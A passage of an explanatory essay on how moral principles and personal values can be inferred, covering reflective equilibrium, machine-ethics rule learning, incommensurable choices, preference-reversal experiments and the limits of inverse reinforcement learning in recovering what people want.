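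Rawls's seventh condition raises another doubt. The team explains the first verdict by saying that a health worker must respect a competent adult's fully autonomous decision. If the ethicists reached the verdict by applying that principle, the program has only recovered a principle they already used. The rest of the rule, on how much harm or lost benefit justifies a challenge, is more likely to be a discovery, since Anderson and Anderson believe nobody had stated it before.

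Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to how the system treats autonomy. They imagine a company that gets an innocent manager sent to prison, which benefits 10,000 shareholders. To condemn this, they argue, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, but only at −2 if there were one shareholder. This would be a serious problem for a system that added up scores, but the learned rule uses thresholds, so no amount of benefit to a patient can outweigh a fully autonomous refusal. However, the team designed its scale for a single patient who is also the only person to benefit, and their results don't show how to extend it to shareholders.

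### Computational reflective equilibrium

Both Andersons later joined a larger group that wants to apply the method more widely. The group's paper, *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), proposes a *computational reflective equilibrium*, in which researchers write principles as logic, formulas or code, and measure moral intuitions in representative samples of experts and the public. They then compare the two on test cases and revise either the principle or the intuition when they conflict. Other projects use public votes, or people's choices between AI-written answers, as their starting judgements.

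The main example is deciding who should receive donated kidneys. In the "formalize" stage, researchers might write an algorithm that gives priority to patients in better general health. In the "evaluate" stage, they might find that it disadvantages poorer patients, who are more likely to have other illnesses. This would reveal a concern people already had but had not stated. The researchers would add it to the principles and test again.

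This process needs something like Rawls's conditions, because an algorithm that learns from people's decisions will learn their prejudices too. Awad and colleagues suggest training a program on past decisions about who gets intensive care, to find factors that influence doctors but don't appear in any guideline. Ethicists and clinicians, with advice from the public, would then judge whether each factor is a sound criterion or a bias. For allocating kidneys, Awad and colleagues describe a way to correct the public's answers. Researchers first ask people which features of a patient are morally relevant, then use choices between pairs of patients to estimate how much weight people give each feature. They then adjust the weights according to evidence about what unbiased people would choose.

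The proposal leaves open whether a principle or a widespread intuition should give way when they conflict. It requires collective reflection, but people can reflect together and still disagree.

### Why trust the starting judgements?

All these methods assume that the judgements they start from have some credibility. Weissbord's *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories* collects objections to this assumption from three philosophers. Peter Singer asks why we should not assume instead that our moral judgements come from "discarded religious systems" or from customs that some group once needed to survive. He adds that if two societies start from different judgements, each may end up with its own "valid" theory, and neither will be wrong. Richard Brandt argues that holding a belief firmly does nothing to justify it, so making such beliefs coherent may be "no more than a reshuffling of moral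 prejudices". R. M. Hare thinks that Rawls relies on "a cosy unanimity" with his readers, and that people's moral judgements can test only anthropological theories about what people think they ought to do.

Walter's narrow equilibrium is exactly what Brandt has in mind, because Walter has organized his opinions about sons and businesses into a principle without asking why sons should come first.

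The philosopher Norman Daniels replies that wide equilibrium brings in background theories, such as theories about what persons are or what morality is for. These must support a principle on grounds at least partly independent of the judgements the principle fits. Suppose Walter says that women are naturally unsuited to business, but believes it only because he thinks that sons should inherit. His theory then adds nothing to the case for that principle. If he has to find separate evidence for the theory, he may discover that it is false. Daniels adds that no judgement is exempt from revision, not even the judgement that causing gratuitous pain is wrong.

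Weissbord points out that the background theories also rest partly on considered judgements. If we trust a theory because we trust the judgements behind it, Singer can repeat his question. If we trust it because it leads to principles we find acceptable, we are relying on coherence again. Daniels suggests that people may agree about some background theories because those theories are roughly true, but Weissbord wants evidence of that. His criticism is weaker where a theory makes factual claims. Walter can find out whether daughters can run farms by looking at farms. Wide equilibrium can therefore expose prejudices that depend on factual mistakes, but it protects much less against other prejudices.

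Rawls had replied to a similar doubt in 1951 by comparing ethics with inductive logic, the study of how evidence supports conclusions. We test rules of evidence by whether they fit our judgements about which conclusions the evidence supports, and he thought it unreasonable to demand more of ethics. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because bad rules of evidence lead to false predictions, and it is hard to say what the equivalent failure would be for bad moral principles.

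If we only want to know what people value, Hare's objection is close to a concession, because an account of what people think they ought to do is what we were looking for. Likewise, two societies with different equilibria may simply have different values. The objections are much stronger against anyone who also claims that the principles are correct.

Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, notes that the sixth of Rawls's conditions for trustworthy judgements admits only those on which nearly all competent judges agree. The method may then justify only, or mostly, what people already widely accept. Rawls hoped that principles drawn from agreed cases would settle disputed ones. But as the burn patient example showed, rules that give the same answer in every settled case can give different answers in the next one, and if experts disagree about that case, we can't use their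 judgements to choose between the rules.

The Andersons accept this limit for machines, which they think should probably not act where ethicists have reached no consensus. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may have to act anyway, because doing nothing is also a choice. They propose deriving rules from the requirement that an agent's reasons still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. Their proposal avoids polling ethicists, but they must still justify the requirement to anyone who doubts it.

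### Is there a principle to find?

*Particularists*, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, doubt that any set of principles underlies good moral judgement. They argue that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. The pleasure an act would give someone is usually a reason to do it, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. Likewise, Maria's promise normally gives her a reason to go to dinner, but it might give her none if her friend had extracted it with threats.

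This goes further than saying that duties conflict. W. D. Ross, whose theory the Andersons adopted, held that a promise is still a reason to act even when a more important duty outweighs it. Their program depends on the same idea, because its rules set only minimum scores. An option that passes would still pass if it scored higher on a duty, so the program could never learn that avoiding harm sometimes counts against an act. Particularists would also reject the reasoning that made 12 of its 14 answers easy.

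One reply is that moral principles are defaults. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes ethical rules as commonly understood to allow exceptions, and recommends *non-monotonic* logics for them, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. "Maria promised, so she should go" holds until we learn about the threats. This captures how people usually reason about promises, but it doesn't fully answer particularists. An explication has to give the right verdict in each case, so someone must state the exceptions, and particularists expect the list to be endless.

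Rawls conceded that nobody could know whether a complete explication exists until someone produced one, and he thought people who don't believe in it are unlikely to try. In the meantime, he expected people to find satisfactory principles for limited areas. This is a sensible reply, since a rule for refusals of treatment could be sound even if no rule covered the whole of morality.

When two patients have identical scores but ethicists give different verdicts, Anderson and Anderson conclude that the scheme has missed a morally relevant feature or that its scale is too coarse, and they add the feature or refine the scale. Such a repair is always possible, so a single one is no evidence against particularism. The pattern of repairs would be better evidence. If every few patients required a new feature, the particularists would probably be right about refusals of treatment. If additions became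 rare and the existing rule kept predicting verdicts on patients nobody had considered, it would be hard to maintain that there was no principle.

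## The view that deliberation partly makes our values

Some philosophers and psychologists argue that a person facing a hard conflict between her values may have no ranking of the options until she settles on one. If so, no observer could have worked out the ranking beforehand, because it didn't exist. Particularism doesn't imply this view, since a particularist can believe that each hard case has a right answer that a perceptive enough judge would see.

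### Sartre's student

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) describes a student who asked his advice during the German occupation of France. The student's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the student wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French forces in England. His father was inclined to collaborate with the Germans. But his mother lived alone with the student and had no other comfort. He was sure to help her if he stayed, while if he left he might help a whole nation, or he might get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office.

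Sartre looks for something that could settle the choice. Christian doctrine requires the student to love his neighbour, but doesn't specify whether that means his mother or his countrymen. Under Kant's ethics he must treat people as ends and never merely as means, but whichever side he chooses, he risks treating the other as a means. The student proposed to go by his feelings and stay if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her. Sartre replies that the student can measure that love only by an act that has "defined and ratified" it. If he stays and then cites his love as the reason, he is arguing in a circle. Sartre's advice was "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

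This view resembles revealed preference theory, since both tie what a person values to what he does. But a revealed preference theorist can say that the student preferred staying with his mother all along, if he would have stayed whenever the choice arose. Sartre holds that there was no fact about whether the student loved her enough to stay until he acted.

The argument about feelings is weaker than Sartre suggests. If the student had already turned down a good job in another city to be near his mother, he would have some evidence of how much she mattered to him. But it might not settle whether she mattered more to him than avenging his brother, since he had never had to choose between the two.

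The philosopher Charles Taylor raised a more serious objection. If the student could invent his values, he could escape the dilemma by deciding that his mother had no claim on him. He can't do that, which is why the choice is so painful. At most, then, he invents a ranking of two claims he already recognises.

He may not be inventing even that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people attribute his difficulty to uncertainty about consequences. They say the student ought to go if he knew he would make a real difference to the war, and ought to stay if he knew he would make almost none. We could test this explanation by imagining that he knows exactly what would happen in England. If he would still be torn, his problem is more than a lack of information. Even then, his failure to see which claim is stronger wouldn't prove that neither is stronger.

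### What the losing claim leaves behind

Sartre also holds that we always affirm the value of what we choose, because we can never choose what seems worse to us. This tells us little about the option we give up, which Ross (1930) says more about in *The Right and the Good*. He calls a feature of an act a *prima facie duty* if it would make the act our duty if the act had no other morally significant feature. His list, which he doesn't claim is complete, covers keeping promises, making up for wrongs, returning favours, distributing happiness according to merit, helping others, improving ourselves and not harming people.

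Several of these duties can apply at once, and Ross offers no formula for weighing them. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. Ross thinks we should keep the promise unless the difference is much larger, but he doesn't say how much larger. In his view, we have to study the situation until we form an opinion about which duty is more pressing, and we can never be certain that we are right.

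Ross compares this with judging whether a poem is beautiful overall when only some of its qualities are. Sartre compares moral choice with painting a picture, where nobody can say in advance what the artist should paint. A reader can misjudge an existing poem, but a painter who has yet to paint has no finished picture to misjudge. Ross believes we discover our basic duties, much as we discover truths of arithmetic.

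Because an outweighed duty still matters, Ross thinks that someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve another person's distress should feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and should somehow make it up to the person she let down.

Bernard Williams developed this thought in *Ethical consistency*, first published in 1965, by comparing moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If Maria believes both that dinner is on Thursday and that it is on Friday, and then learns that it is on Friday, she drops the first belief and has no reason to regret losing it. But if she wants to go to a dinner and a concert on the same night and chooses the dinner, she may still wish she had heard the music. Williams thought that moral claims are more like desires, and that we can still feel regret about the claim we didn't act on.

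The view that both claims survive faces a logical obstacle. In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, the king ought to lead his fleet to Troy and ought to spare his daughter, but the fleet can't sail unless he sacrifices her. If he ought to do each, it seems to follow that he ought to do both. But he can't, and most philosophers accept that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. Williams rejects the inference from "he ought to do each" to "he ought to do both".

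In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen (2011) finds that too drastic, because we often need this step. Suppose Smith ought either to fight in the army or to do alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. We have to combine these two obligations to conclude that he ought to do alternative service. Beirlaen would allow the step only when the person can do both things, which avoids the contradiction in Agamemnon's case and keeps the conclusion in Smith's.

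A further question is why a defeated claim should cause regret. Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, argues that Williams needs an extra step to explain this, and ordinary choices suggest that Fives is right. Someone with good reason to order the soup but better reason to order the fish seldom regrets missing the soup. Perhaps Maria's promise is different because her friend was relying on it.

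Kahn (2011), in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*, distinguishes claims that are outweighed from claims that are cancelled. If Maria's friend had phoned to say she was too tired for dinner, that would have cancelled the promise, and Maria would have had nothing to make up for. The client's 5,000 pounds could outweigh the promise but not cancel it.

This gives an observer a new kind of evidence. Almost anybody might go to a meeting for 5,000 pounds, so an observer learns little about whether Maria values promises from the fact that she went. Her behaviour afterwards is more informative. Suppose that someone who values promises would apologise and rearrange the dinner at her own expense nine times out of ten, and someone who doesn't would do so three times out of ten. An observer who starts at even odds and sees Maria do this should now be 75% confident that promises matter to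 her (0.9/(0.9 + 0.3)). An apology alone would be weaker evidence, since it is so easy to do.

Her apology wouldn't show that she chose wrongly. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Edmund Santurri, an army medic has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She intensely regrets causing the pain, but doesn't believe she did wrong. Critics of Williams use such cases to argue that regret doesn't prove that someone faced a real moral dilemma. They may be right, but the medic's regret is still good evidence about her values, because an observer who saw only the amputation might conclude that she doesn't mind hurting people.

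### Two careers

Regret is compatible with a definite ranking, since the medic has no doubt that saving the soldier's life mattered more than sparing him pain. In other conflicts there may be no ranking. Suppose Hana is deciding whether to become a cabinet-maker or a nurse. She has tried both and talked to people in both jobs, and neither career seems better to her. If she valued them equally, a slight improvement to one would make it seem better than the other. But when the cabinet-maker offers her a slightly better workshop, she prefers it to the old one and still doesn't think cabinet-making is better than nursing.

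If the careers had been equal, any improvement to one should have made it better than the other. The improvement didn't, so they were not equal. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*, and Joseph Raz made it central to his account of *incommensurability* in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

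A simple model shows how someone could be in this position without being confused. Hana gives each career two scores out of ten, one for how much it helps people and one for the craft involved. She thinks helping should count for between 40% and 60% of the total, and has no reason to be more precise.

| Career | Helping | Craft | Total if helping counts for 40% | Total if helping counts for 60% |
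|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet-making | 2 | 7 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Cabinet-making with the better workshop | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Nursing | 7 | 2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

If she ranks one option above another only when it scores higher at every weight she finds reasonable, the better workshop ranks above the old one. Neither version of cabinet-making ranks above or below nursing. If its craft score were above 9.5, cabinet-making would score higher than nursing at all of those weights and so rank above it.

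Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this a *preferential gap*. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people's preferences are incomplete in this way. A utility function can't represent such a gap because it gives every option a single number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

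A sceptic can reply that Hana has an exact weight but doesn't know it, or that "better" is too vague a word for these two careers. The first reply is plausible when more experience would help, but less so if she has done both jobs for years and still can't say.

If the gap is real, her choice doesn't necessarily show which career she ranked higher. Suppose she becomes a nurse. An observer who assumes she ranked nursing higher will conclude that helping counts for at least half of her total, although any weight from 40% to 60% was open to her. The observer may also read her long hesitation as a sign that the careers were almost equal, and wrongly predict that a better workshop would have changed her choice.

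She could even break the consistency conditions of revealed preference theory without making a mistake. If she chose cabinet-making over nursing one year, and the next year chose nursing over cabinet-making with the better workshop, each choice could be reasonable. But because she also prefers cabinet-making with the better workshop to cabinet-making without it, her preferences would form a cycle, and no ranking would fit them all.

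### Commitment

Ruth Chang thinks that options like Hana's can still be compared. She says that they are *on a par*, a relation different from being better, worse or equal. Hana's existing reasons don't settle what to do, but Chang argues that Hana can create a new reason by committing herself to caring for the sick, and so become someone for whom that counts more. She would then have most reason to be a nurse, and a reason to turn down the better workshop if the cabinet-maker offers it again.

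In the model, her commitment moves the weight on helping to 60%. Her ranking is then real, but an observer who assumed she had it before she chose would be wrong.

Chang gives the will a smaller role than Sartre does. She thinks we can commit ourselves only where our other reasons don't settle the choice, so nobody can gain a reason to drink paint by committing to it. It still seems odd that a person can create a reason just by willing it, since she could presumably withdraw it the next day. Promises make the idea a little less strange. Maria gave herself a reason to go to dinner just by promising her friend she would, although only her friend could release her from it.

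Hana could also become a nurse without committing to anything, perhaps because the nursing college answered first. Chang calls this drifting. On the day Hana enrols, an observer can't tell whether she has committed or drifted. Her later choices would help show which. If she has committed, we would expect her to refuse tempting offers from cabinet-makers and to choose nursing again when leaving would be easy.

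### Preferences made in the asking

Hana's career choice is important and unusual, but psychologists have found that people may also construct preferences when they answer simple questions. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic experiments in 1971, using pairs of bets like this one.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
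| Long shot | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of six pairs. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of these students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, was much less common.

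These answers contradict each other. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet to the long shot, but would sell the safe bet for $3.50 and the long shot for no less than $5. A trader could sell her the long shot for $5, let her swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet back for $3.50. She would be $1.50 poorer and own neither bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people think about the bets differently when they set a price. They start from the amount they could win, $4 or $16, and don't adjust it enough for the chance of losing. When they choose, they give more weight to the probabilities. If that is right, there is no special reason to treat either answer as the person's real preference.

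Economists suspected that the students had been careless because nothing was at stake. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers played with their own money, and found the same pattern. David Grether and Charles Plott then ran experiments openly designed to discredit the psychologists' results as applied to economics. Their 1979 paper reported that when people chose the safe bet, they then put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time without real incentives and about 70% of the time with them.

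Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a model that would allow for such results. A person first evaluates the options separately on each value that matters, then combines those evaluations into a ranking that depends on the context, and finally decides. On this model, the values may be there from the start, and deliberation mainly makes the trade-offs between them, which the person may work out only when they have to choose.

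### Discovering or constructing?

Plott later offered a different explanation, the *discovered preference hypothesis* (1996), in which people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. Their first answers in an unfamiliar situation are impulsive and often inconsistent. With repetition and real incentives they learn what they want, and eventually how to anticipate what others will do. People who are asked only once about strange bets in an experiment are still at the first stage.

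Some evidence supports him. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) reported that reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds in which the experimenters exploited them, much as the trader did above. James Cox and Grether (1996) found that people's bids mostly agreed with their choices by the fifth round of a repeated auction.

But people can become consistent without discovering a preference. Someone who keeps losing $1.50 has a good reason to make her answers agree, and she could do that by changing either one. Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer (2009) found that experience in repeated auctions removed the usual reversals but produced the opposite kind, with people choosing the long shot and pricing the safe bet higher. That is hard to explain if the auctions only revealed what people already wanted.

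A better test would be to start two similar groups with different questions and give both plenty of practice. If people are discovering their preferences, the two groups should end up with much the same spread of rankings, whereas if people are constructing them, the first question should have a lasting effect on their rankings.

The way people talk supports the view that we discover our values rather than make them. Maria might say that she only found out how much her friend's dinners meant to her when the friend moved abroad. She didn't decide to miss them, and might have been happier not missing them. People also say that they chose wrongly. Sartre's student might join the Free French and then realise, in an English barracks, that he should have stayed with his mother. That would be puzzling if his choice had made the Free French matter more to him. Someone who thinks we construct our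 values could answer that he is now ranking his mother and the Free French afresh, but this sounds like an excuse if he felt the same dread before he left.

Stable choices are weaker evidence. If Maria always puts a medical emergency above dinner, including the first time one arises, she probably had that ranking already. But if Hana still turns down workshops after ten years as a nurse, she may have always preferred nursing or may have committed herself to it at twenty-two. To tell which, we would need to know how she felt about small improvements before she chose.

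The discovery view therefore works best where people get repeated feedback, as with food or friends, and where one value clearly outweighs another. The construction view is more convincing for one-time choices between things people have rarely compared, and for questions whose answers change with the wording. Maria's emergency fits the discovery view, while her contract may fit the construction view.

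Suppose an observer wants to know more precisely how much a woman values her promise to have dinner with a friend, and asks whether she would cancel for 1,000 pounds. If she has never weighed her friend's evening against that much money, she may be deciding for the first time when she answers. She might arrive at a different value if asked instead for the lowest sum she would accept.

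## Can behaviour alone settle what an agent values?

Suppose Maria knows exactly how much a promise is worth to her before anyone asks, and an observer knows everything she does and everything she would do in any situation she might meet. Could the observer work out what she values? Computer scientists have studied this question closely because they would like machines to learn what people want by watching them.

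### Searching for a reward function

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Somebody has to supply the *reward function*, a numerical score for states or actions that stands for what the agent wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives chess as an easy case, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is much less clear how to score a robot that is scrambling an egg. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal or nearly so.

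At each step the agent is in some state *s* and takes an action *a*, which leads to a new state, perhaps with some element of chance. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

R(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γR(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²R(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

Here R is the reward function and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

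For example, suppose Maria and her friend have dinner every month, and every month her employer offers her 200 pounds to work that evening instead. If she goes to dinner, the friendship is warm the following month, and if she works, it is cool. Let *d* be what the dinner itself is worth to her in pounds, let *w* be what a month of warm friendship is worth, and let γ be 0.9. Maria always goes to dinner. That policy is optimal if

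*d* + 0.9*w* ≥ 200.

The search therefore finds many reward functions. Maria may love the dinners and not care about the friendship (*d* = 200, *w* = 0), or she may be bored by the dinners and go for the friendship (*d* = 0, *w* = 250).

Real people are not perfectly consistent, so most methods assume that they follow something like the softmax rule, applied to the total future reward from each action. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inverse reinforcement learning to the study of revealed preferences and note that people use it either to imitate someone's behaviour or to understand their preferences. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a skilled driver doesn't need to know what the driver really wanted, as long as the copy drives well, but someone who wants to understand the driver does need to know.

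### Three kinds of ambiguity

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) distinguish three reasons why behaviour may not identify a reward function, two of which they take from Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh.

One ambiguity comes from rescaling. If we double every reward, or add 50 to all of them, the same policies remain best. This is harmless because the agent's ranking of policies doesn't change. For example, Maria would keep just as many promises under the softmax rule if her utilities were −0.13 and −2.13 instead of 3 and 1. Economists usually pick one version by convention. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), they often set the reward for doing nothing at zero.

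Behaviour can also be ambiguous because the observer has seen the agent in too few environments. We can't tell whether Maria cares about the dinners or the friendship because, so far, she has never had one without the other. If her friend were about to emigrate and the friendship would cool whatever Maria did, a Maria bored by the dinners would take the overtime. Observers can remove this ambiguity by watching the agent in enough different environments, provided the agent acts optimally in them.

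Armstrong and Mindermann add a third problem: we don't know how rational the agent is. If Maria goes to the last dinner, she may enjoy dinners, or she may have overestimated how much difference going would make. Watching her in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because we don't know which of her choices there are mistakes either.

### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair. The reward function R stands for what she wants, and the *planner* *p* turns what she wants into what she does. The planner includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. If her policy is π, a pair is *compatible* with it when

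*p*(R) = π.

They also assume that the observer already knows π and the environment perfectly. π covers all of Maria's actions, including what she says, so he can predict everything she will ever do, and watching her for longer would teach him nothing.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner *p* that produces π when given R. The one-line proof takes *p* to be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. For example, suppose we decide that Maria's only goal is to make her friend miserable. If we pair that goal with a planner that goes to dinner, drives neighbours to hospital and apologises no matter what the goal is, the pair would predict everything she does.

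The second half of the theorem is that if we fix the planner first, then for any policy that planner could produce, some reward function makes it do so. The restriction to policies the planner could produce may rule out little. For example, if we set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, a softmax chooser who ignores the future will reproduce any behaviour in which every action has some chance of happening. We got −0.13 and −2.13 this way. A softmax model's perfect fit to Maria's behaviour is therefore no evidence that she plans that way.

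Three compatible pairs are especially easy to construct.

| Reading of Maria | Her planner | Reward for what she does | Reward for anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with her apparent values | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Perfectly anti-rational, with the opposite values | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent, with no values | Does what Maria does, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

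The rational reading departs from common sense because it gives a reward of 1 to everything Maria does, so she can never make a mistake. If she misses a dinner because she wrote the wrong date in her diary, this reading implies that she wanted to miss it. On the anti-rational reading, she hates keeping promises and hates money, and always does what she likes least. On the indifferent reading, she acts the same way but nothing matters to her.

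These readings make the same predictions, but the difference between them matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help Maria. Suppose an assistant has to choose between dinner and overtime for her, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. The worst mistake leaves her 2 worse off. Always picking dinner risks that mistake, while tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no policy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its expected loss at least half the largest loss possible.

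They call their result an instance of Hume's point that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is". The comparison is loose, since what Maria wants is also a matter of fact. The result is closer to the underdetermination that philosophers found when they tried to interpret Karla, although those philosophers at least assumed she was roughly rational. A charitable interpreter would immediately reject the hypothesis that Maria is anti-rational, but he would be relying on charity rather than on anything he had seen her do.

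### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this impossibility result holds even if we assume that simple explanations are more likely. That assumption usually removes results of this kind, and scientists reject contrived theories all the time, so the obvious response to these readings is to call them contrived and prefer a simpler one.

They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any compatible pair contains the instructions for Maria's behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward function produces that behaviour. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour. Suppose that program is a million characters long. To build the indifferent reading, we take the program and add a short instruction to run it whatever the reward. To build the rational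 reading, we add instructions to score 1 for whatever the program does and 0 for anything else, then choose the highest score. The anti-rational reading also needs a couple of minus signs. All three come within a few dozen characters of the shortest possible length.

A sensible account of Maria is probably longer, because it must also specify which of her acts are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, supported by evidence that such judgements are complicated. In one experiment they cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of someone's values would have to specify how large this effect is for that person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. Americans and Indians explain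 the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with people about the right answer to a puzzle about gambles, some of them changed their minds. An account of which of Maria's acts are mistakes would therefore contain information about its writer as well as about her.

The conjecture could be wrong. If Maria's brain really does work by planning towards goals, the shortest program for her behaviour might already contain a goal and a planner, and a sensible account would then need few extra characters. But another of their arguments would survive. Take any sensible pair (*p*, R), and let −*p* be the planner that reverses whatever reward function it receives and then plans as *p* would. Two reversals cancel out:

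−*p*(−R) = *p*(R) = π.

The reversed pair is only slightly longer than the sensible one. So even if a preference for simplicity led us to the right account of Maria, it would give us almost no reason to prefer that account to one in which she wants the exact opposite.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting the program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three readings in the table. But we could then treat Maria as indifferent on weekdays and perfectly rational at weekends, and divide the complexity between planner and reward however we liked.

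The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account of Maria is the single character 0 and every other account is enormously long. Switching from one language to another changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which it takes little code to reverse a reward function or pick the highest score. They admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

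Observing more behaviour does not make the choice of language matter less, because every compatible pair predicts the same behaviour. In most scientific problems, more evidence does reduce its importance, because the data eventually count against the wrong theories. A language that made human motives easy to describe could favour the sensible account, but its designer would already need to know what human motives are like. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, which specify what counts as a mistake or a real value and cannot come from observation alone.

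### Where the assumptions might come from

People infer one another's values every day, so they must already be making such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think, based on his manner, that he has the tens.

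In practice, we would soon find out what Alice wants from her other behaviour. A later post by Armstrong, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, mentions what she tells her closest friends and what she does if she glimpses Bob's cards. But an Alice who wants Bob could behave, in every situation, exactly as if she wanted money. We ignore this possibility because no human being we know of is like that. Armstrong thinks that the assumptions we use to interpret each other are much the same from person to person. Most people agree that drink impairs judgement, for instance, and agree about when somebody is angry. He describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" because researchers could find out which assumptions people make and then use them to interpret anybody.

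Commenters on the post objected that this doesn't remove the difficulty, because the way Maria reads other people is as hidden as her values and the theorem applies to it too. Armstrong conceded that it would be no easier to extract than her values, but he thought we could do so by looking inside the agent. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimated its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, even though both versions would call in this hand. This is a good answer, but it relies on more than behaviour. It also requires us to know what the parts of the program mean, since a variable labelled "probability of winning" might track something else. Nobody has labelled the parts of a brain, and one commenter doubted that neuroscientists could identify them within ten years.

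Agreement also doesn't guarantee that people are right, because they may all be making the same mistake. Still, everyone's assumptions rule out the anti-rational Maria, so she is of little practical concern. The hard cases are those where people's assumptions differ, such as whether Maria's contract was a considered choice or a lapse.

Researchers can state their assumptions about some mistakes explicitly. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, who built particular biases into the planner, such as giving immediate rewards too much weight, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. The softmax rule treats mistakes as random, so it goes wrong when somebody repeats the same one. If a man plans a run every evening but stays in bed every morning, an observer using the softmax rule will conclude that he doesn't value running,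 while an observer who allows for the bias can conclude that he values it a good deal. But calling this a bias is itself an assumption, as it was for the person who planned an investment and backed out on the day.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modelled a different limit, on how far ahead people plan. People look only a few steps ahead, and the number of steps depends on the situation, whereas standard methods assume that they plan indefinitely far ahead. The researchers built this limit into the planner and tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated motorway. The model's top-ranked action matched what people did 65% of the time on the road and 72% on the motorway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method.

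But a program that copied people's actions, without inferring any reward, did better still, at 69% and 79%. Predicting behaviour is therefore a poor test of whether a method has found what people want. The new method's rewards were fairly similar to the standard method's, with average correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. This is some evidence that the inferred rewards don't depend entirely on the planner, though both methods could be wrong in the same way.

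A third approach starts with tasks where we already know the goal. If we are sure that Maria wants to win at chess, we can attribute her poor moves to her planning rather than her values. We could learn how she plans from her chess games, then use that to infer what she wants elsewhere. This assumes that she does want to win, which would be false of Alice if she were losing on purpose. It also assumes that Maria plans her friendships the way she plans her chess.

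### When the planner is slightly wrong

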